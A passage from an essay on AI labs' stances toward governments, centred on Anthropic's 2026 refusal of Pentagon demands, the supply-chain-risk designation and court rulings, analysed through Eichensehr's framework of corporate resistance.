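Anthropic wanted tighter limits for the middle tier and a ban on selling China the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Google, which rents out computing power around the world, supported the rule's security aims but complained that it placed "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI wanted to let more countries into the top tier if they committed to using AI according to democratic principles. It described this as a strategy for exporting "democratic AI" and proposed judging countries partly by the size of their markets.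 It also urged the government to consider banning Chinese models such as DeepSeek, according to MLex's *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China* (2025).

Each lab took a position that suits it, and the three disagreed considerably about how many countries should count as friends and how much the others should be allowed to buy. None of the positions is neutral, because all three labs accepted that the US government should use chips to keep an advantage over its rivals.

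### Whether any lab still claims to be neutral

None of the three labs treats all governments alike. OpenAI comes closest, because it says it has a duty to "all of humanity" and that its interests are therefore broader than those of any one government. But in the same principles, OpenAI gives the United States a distinctive role as its home and expects to do national security work with the United States and its allies. It concedes that some important American allies may not fit a "democracy-based framework", and says that strategic alignment may then matter, though it should not settle the question alone. The Emirates, where OpenAI is building its Stargate cluster, would be an obvious example of such an ally. In an earlier document on security, OpenAI said it aimed to build an international coalition for "U.S.-built democratic AI".

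The labs retain a little neutrality in what they refuse to do. OpenAI says it will not support uses that conflict with its principles, "regardless of the partner". It rules out mass domestic surveillance by any government, which it defines as surveillance of people within that government's own jurisdiction. As stated, the prohibition applies equally to France and the United States, which matches the "least favored-nation" half of Eichensehr's definition.

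But the prohibition protects people from their own governments and does little to protect them from foreign ones. Amodei expressly supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. A German who uses Claude or ChatGPT therefore has little assurance from either company's statement that American agencies won't use the same model to spy on Germans. Smith had promised to protect customers everywhere, and foreign customers most needed that promise from an American company.

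### Taking sides without taking orders

A company can be even-handed among states without being independent of its own state, and vice versa. A firm that obeys the local law in every country treats governments fairly evenly but is independent of none of them. A lab can favour its own country without doing everything that country's government wants, just as France remained an American ally after refusing to join the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

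Anthropic, the clearest case of the opposite combination, was at least as partisan as its competitors about China, but it alone refused the Pentagon's demand to allow every lawful use. Google kept less independence. Its contract states that its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought the contract even required Google to remove technical safeguards that blocked lawful government uses. Yet that February, Google had pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Google could still decline to build a particular weapon, but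 it had given up most of its say over how the Pentagon used Gemini.

Losing neutrality makes a company's independence harder to defend. Apple could tell the FBI that if it helped the US government, it would have to help every other government too. A lab that won't sell to Chinese companies can't use that argument, so it needs another reason to refuse a request from its own democratic government.

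### The non-proliferation argument

*The Non-Proliferation Trap*, from the Indian think tank the Takshashila Institution, argues that Anthropic and other labs brought this problem on themselves by spending years comparing AI to nuclear weapons and asking for controls on its spread. In its account, the labs expected to be the technology's responsible stewards, and the controls would also have kept out competitors. But if AI is as powerful as a nuclear weapon, the paper argues, an elected government has a better claim to control it than a company does, so the Pentagon could accept the labs' comparison and still reject their role as stewards. The paper draws on the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who thinks that AI will spread anyway and that open development is therefore safer than leaving it to a few stewards.

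The Takshashila Institution's argument about legitimacy is good, but its account of what moved the Pentagon is less convincing. It cites no official who relied on the nuclear comparison. The Pentagon had threatened both to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards and to exclude the company as a security risk. Amodei called these threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was essential and the other that it was dangerous. Only the first fits the idea that AI is too important to leave in private hands, and the Pentagon carried out the second. The export order of June 2026, three months after the think tank's article, is much better evidence for its case, because officials then treated a model as too dangerous to let foreigners have.

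The labs can also reply that controlling a dangerous technology is different from commanding the people who make it. A government can decide who may own explosives without gaining the right to make a particular factory build any bomb it wants. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose another supplier, and claimed only that Anthropic could decline to supply two uses. The Pentagon is also only one part of the elected government. OpenAI agrees that democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, rather than "a small group of private actors", but it also warns that powerful AI in any government's hands can weaken the checks on that government. On this view, Congress and the courts have as much claim to control AI on the public's behalf as the department that wants to buy it.

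This reply is strongest while Congress has not legislated on the issue. If Congress required labs to supply the military for every lawful use, a company that had argued for democratic control of AI would find it hard to object that the government had no right to make that decision.

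## Resistance: when a lab refuses its own government, and by what right

When Apple refused to help the FBI in 2016, it could claim to speak for everyone who owned an iPhone. Anthropic was in a more awkward position when it refused the Pentagon ten years later, because the Pentagon was its customer and many of the people the refusal protected had never used its products. Eichensehr's triangle model explains Apple's refusal well but Anthropic's only in part.

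### How the triangle works

The key question in Eichensehr's triangle of governments, companies and users is which of them are on the same side. A company tends to fight a government when it can credibly claim to be protecting its users and has a plausible legal argument.

A company tends to "fold", or comply without a fight, when its users and the government seem to agree. The usual sign of agreement is a law that a democracy has passed. Many European countries forbid hate speech that is legal in the United States, and American companies generally remove it in those countries, since they have little reason to overrule the voters. They also routinely hand over account contents when the authorities produce a valid warrant.

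In a country that isn't democratic, the law is much weaker evidence of what users want. When Apple removed apps from its Chinese store that helped people get round censorship, critics accused it of siding with the government against its users. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, argued that Chinese customers were better off if Apple stayed. Eichensehr finds this defence "highly debatable" but possibly reasonable.

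Users can also disagree with each other. A French regulator ordered Google to remove certain search results worldwide, and Google fought the order. Some Europeans wanted old information about themselves forgotten, but people elsewhere might want to find it. In all these cases the company decides for itself what its users want, and Eichensehr warns that it can get this wrong.

### Apple and the FBI

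In February 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write code that would disable some of the security features on a San Bernardino attacker's iPhone, so that the FBI could guess the passcode as many times as it liked. Apple fought the order in court and in public, and its chief executive, Tim Cook, called it an "overreach". The government dropped its demand on the eve of a hearing because it had paid someone else for a way into the phone. The FBI's director suggested that the price was more than $1.3 million.

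Eichensehr counts Apple's dispute with the FBI among the easy cases for her model. Apple's customers all had an interest in secure phones, the FBI was an outsider asking Apple to weaken them, and Apple had a serious legal argument. But no higher court decided whether Apple was right, and the FBI got into the phone anyway, so the outcome was less of a triumph than people often remember.

### What Anthropic refused

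In January 2026 the Pentagon asked for "unrestricted use" of Anthropic's technology for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. In his February statement, Amodei said that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. He said today's AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but allowed that such weapons might one day be needed.

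The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he pointed out was illegal, or in developing weapons that operate without people. If he meant it, the two sides disagreed mainly about who should decide. Amodei answered that the law had not caught up with AI. A promise to stay within the law would not rule out mass surveillance, because agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, and a capable model could assemble them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

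President Trump treated the refusal as a challenge to his authority. He said he would never let a "radical left, woke company" "dictate how our great military fights and wins wars". On 27 February he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists two further measures from 27 February and 3 March. The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

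On the night of Trump's order, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. He said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. After criticism, OpenAI amended it within days to make the surveillance ban more explicit. But OpenAI had also accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard, and Altman said the Pentagon already reflected the agreement's limits in law and policy. The Pentagon was apparently willing to accept limits much like Anthropic's as long as the supplier did not claim the final say over them. Political hostility to Anthropic may also have mattered, since officials called the company "woke".

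### Two lawsuits and two answers

Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March because the Pentagon had invoked two different legal powers, as a reporter for Lawfare explained. In the California suit, Judge Rita Lin issued a provisional ruling for Anthropic in March and a final one on 27 August, and she called the government's evidence "slim". According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), her decision leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude but forbids it to punish the company by cutting it off from other agencies and from contractors' unrelated business.

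The other suit went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while the case was pending. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September the same three judges ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

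The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) depended largely on what counts as a supply-chain risk. The statute defines this as the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product to disrupt its use. The majority held that the Pentagon had ample support for finding such a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed.

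The majority also rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim, reasoning that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused an essential contract term, not because the company had publicly supported regulating AI. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the statutory definition.

Many have criticized the ruling. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of their reading, when Congress's records show it had other threats in mind. In its petition for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic warns of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive".

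The critics seem right about the definition. A general has good reason to buy a different tool if this one may refuse an order halfway through an operation. But Anthropic had openly told the Pentagon what Claude would not do, which does not look like sabotage. Anthropic also pointed out in a motion, summarised in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, that the Pentagon required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while barring other contractors from using it. This is hard to reconcile with an urgent danger, although replacing software in the middle of a war takes time.

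Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The D.C. ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, while Lin has struck down the broader campaign against the company.

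### Where the model fits and where it strains

Anthropic met the legal half of Eichensehr's test. One court agreed with it, and so did one of three judges on the other.

The difficulty is that in Anthropic's case the Pentagon was both the government and the user, whereas in Apple's case the company, the government and the user were three separate parties. Siding with the user would therefore have meant doing what the Pentagon asked. Anthropic's refusal protected Americans whose records an agency might analyse, and anyone who might be near an unreliable weapon. Some of these people use Claude, but most probably don't.

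If everyone a product affects counted as a user, a company could claim to side with some users in almost any dispute, and the model would no longer predict much. The model works better when applied to Anthropic's other customers. In the days after the ban, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American App Store. Ordinary users had no part in the contract, but many evidently liked the refusal, and they rewarded Anthropic commercially for resisting, as Eichensehr saw happen to companies after the Snowden leaks.

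The case for complying was also unclear. The Pentagon belonged to an elected government and promised to obey the law, so it could claim to represent the public. But it wanted permission to do whatever the law allowed, and no law required Anthropic to help. When a European country bans a kind of speech, its legislature has decided the specific question in dispute, but Congress had not decided whether an AI company must supply the military for every lawful use.

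### Between regulation and nationalisation

In 2019, Eichensehr wrote that Western companies that defy their governments "run the risk of regulation, but not of nationalization". Nobody has nationalised Anthropic, which filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. But the designation was also unlike ordinary regulation, which usually sets rules for a whole industry, because it penalised one company. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Eichensehr's statement also covered Western Europe, but Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, thinks the dispute could not have happened in this form there.

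The Pentagon's unfulfilled threat to make Anthropic remove its safeguards came closer to nationalisation. According to Amodei, the Pentagon would have used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies accept and prioritise defence orders. It is unclear whether the president could also use the law to make a company change its product. If the Pentagon had succeeded, Anthropic's shareholders would have kept their shares and profits, but the government would have decided what Claude could refuse to do.

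Eichensehr's framework excludes companies that a government controls or threatens to control. She had China in mind, but a credible threat to dictate the limits of an American model is at least partly a threat of control, and so is the export order that took Anthropic's newest models off the market in June. Neither goes as far as Beijing's demand for a stake in Chinese technology companies. But if such threats became routine, American labs would fit her definition less well than the companies of 2019 did.

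### An unelected company and an elected government

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, gives a more careful version of Trump's complaint. He writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses of its technology, because the military can't plan around such a supplier. Soldiers do need to know what their equipment will do, but that only justifies ending the contract.

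Eichensehr partly answers the charge that companies lack legitimacy by drawing on James Madison. In *The Federalist* No. 51, Madison argued that dividing power between the federal government and the states gives "a double security" to people's rights, because each government checks the other. Eichensehr thinks a powerful company can sometimes check a government in the same way. Companies often know about government demands that individuals never hear of. They can also show a court that the demand affects them, which individuals often can't, and they can afford very good lawyers. This applies well to AI surveillance, since a person whose records an agency had fed to Claude would probably never find out.

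But Americans elect both governments in Madison's argument, whereas users do not elect companies. Apple did not ask iPhone owners to vote before it defied the FBI. Facebook let its users vote on some policies in 2009, but few took part and the company soon stopped holding votes. Eichensehr thinks users' ability to leave gives companies some legitimacy, though she adds that leaving one company is much easier than leaving them all.

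The critics' best point is that many of the Americans whom Anthropic's refusal protected were not its customers, so they could not put pressure on it by closing an account, but they could vote on who runs the Pentagon. But Anthropic withheld only its own help, and by May eight other companies had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. If only one lab could build a model that the military needed, its refusal would work as a veto, and the critics' case would be much stronger.

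### Who controls the labs

Anthropic's governance gives considerable power to people who are supposed to look beyond profit. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they keep this control even if they give away their other shares. They lose it if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days.

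This arrangement makes it easier for Anthropic to refuse a government, because investors who would prefer the military's money can do little to overrule the founders. But it also makes Anthropic less accountable. Eichensehr worried that users who were not shareholders had no say, and at Anthropic even a user who buys shares will have almost none. The public does not choose the trustees and cannot remove them, however wise and public-spirited they may be.

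Eichensehr suggests that companies could earn some legitimacy by meeting public-law values. Legal scholars had mostly applied these values to private firms that do a government's work. She doubts that resisting a government counts as such work, so she argues instead that the values should apply because a company with powers like a government's should accept similar duties. The older reasoning also applies to a lab that supplies the military, because the lab is doing the government's work.

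By these standards Anthropic's record is mixed. It told the public which two uses it refused and why, which is more than the public usually learns about military contracts. It treated its customer less well, if the D.C. Circuit's account is right, because the Pentagon could not always tell in advance what Claude would refuse. A fair procedure would give a government user clear notice of the limits and a quick way to contest a refusal.

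The government also cannot easily write the rules for this itself. Eichensehr points out that officials have little reason to pass laws that would oblige companies to resist them, and that they might use such laws to weaken the companies instead. A more direct solution for military AI would be for Congress to ban the two uses. The limits would then no longer depend on which company won the contract.

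### How long resistance can last

Eichensehr doubted that companies would keep resisting. She thought users might side with the government after a terrorist attack, or get used to surveillance, and companies would then gain little by fighting. Governments could also make resistance harder by banning products, drawing companies into long court cases, breaking them up under competition law or targeting their staff. Her examples of arrests came from Brazil and Italy, but the other measures she listed match Anthropic's year more closely than her remark about regulation and nationalisation does.

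The war in Iran was the kind of shock Eichensehr had in mind, though it seems to have affected the judges more than the users. Anthropic's customers did not desert it, but the court cited the conflict as a reason for refusing to suspend the designation.

Eichensehr hoped that transparency would help keep companies resisting. Google began publishing reports on government requests in 2010, and most of its rivals eventually followed. But these reports mainly cover demands for user data and content removal. They don't show what a lab gave up in a contract negotiation, or what an agency does with a model on a classified network. The D.C. ruling may also make contractors more careful about publicising their disputes with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. If so, the public would hear less about future refusals.

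Competition was also supposed to help, and in consumer technology it did. Amazon drew criticism for not having a transparency report until it published one in 2015. Military contracts create the opposite incentive, because the customer wants fewer restrictions and can buy from whichever company agrees to that. OpenAI's agreement came on the same day that Trump banned Anthropic.

Anthropic still had some support in the industry. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on its side, and so did four trade associations. One of the four, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), called the September decision "troubling" in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) because it left contractors less certain of what might count as a risk. But a company gives up far less by filing a supportive brief than by turning down a contract.

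Civil society did about as much as Eichensehr could have hoped. In 2019 she cited the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that awarded companies stars for standing up to governments. In 2026 the foundation backed Anthropic in court, as did the American Civil Liberties Union, 149 former judges, retired military officers and a group of Catholic theologians. The Pentagon still won, although Thayer's was the only outside brief supporting it that the decision listed.

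Anthropic has been able to keep refusing the government because its founders control it and most of its revenue comes from customers other than the government. A smaller lab that relied on defence contracts would find it much harder to refuse, whatever its principles.
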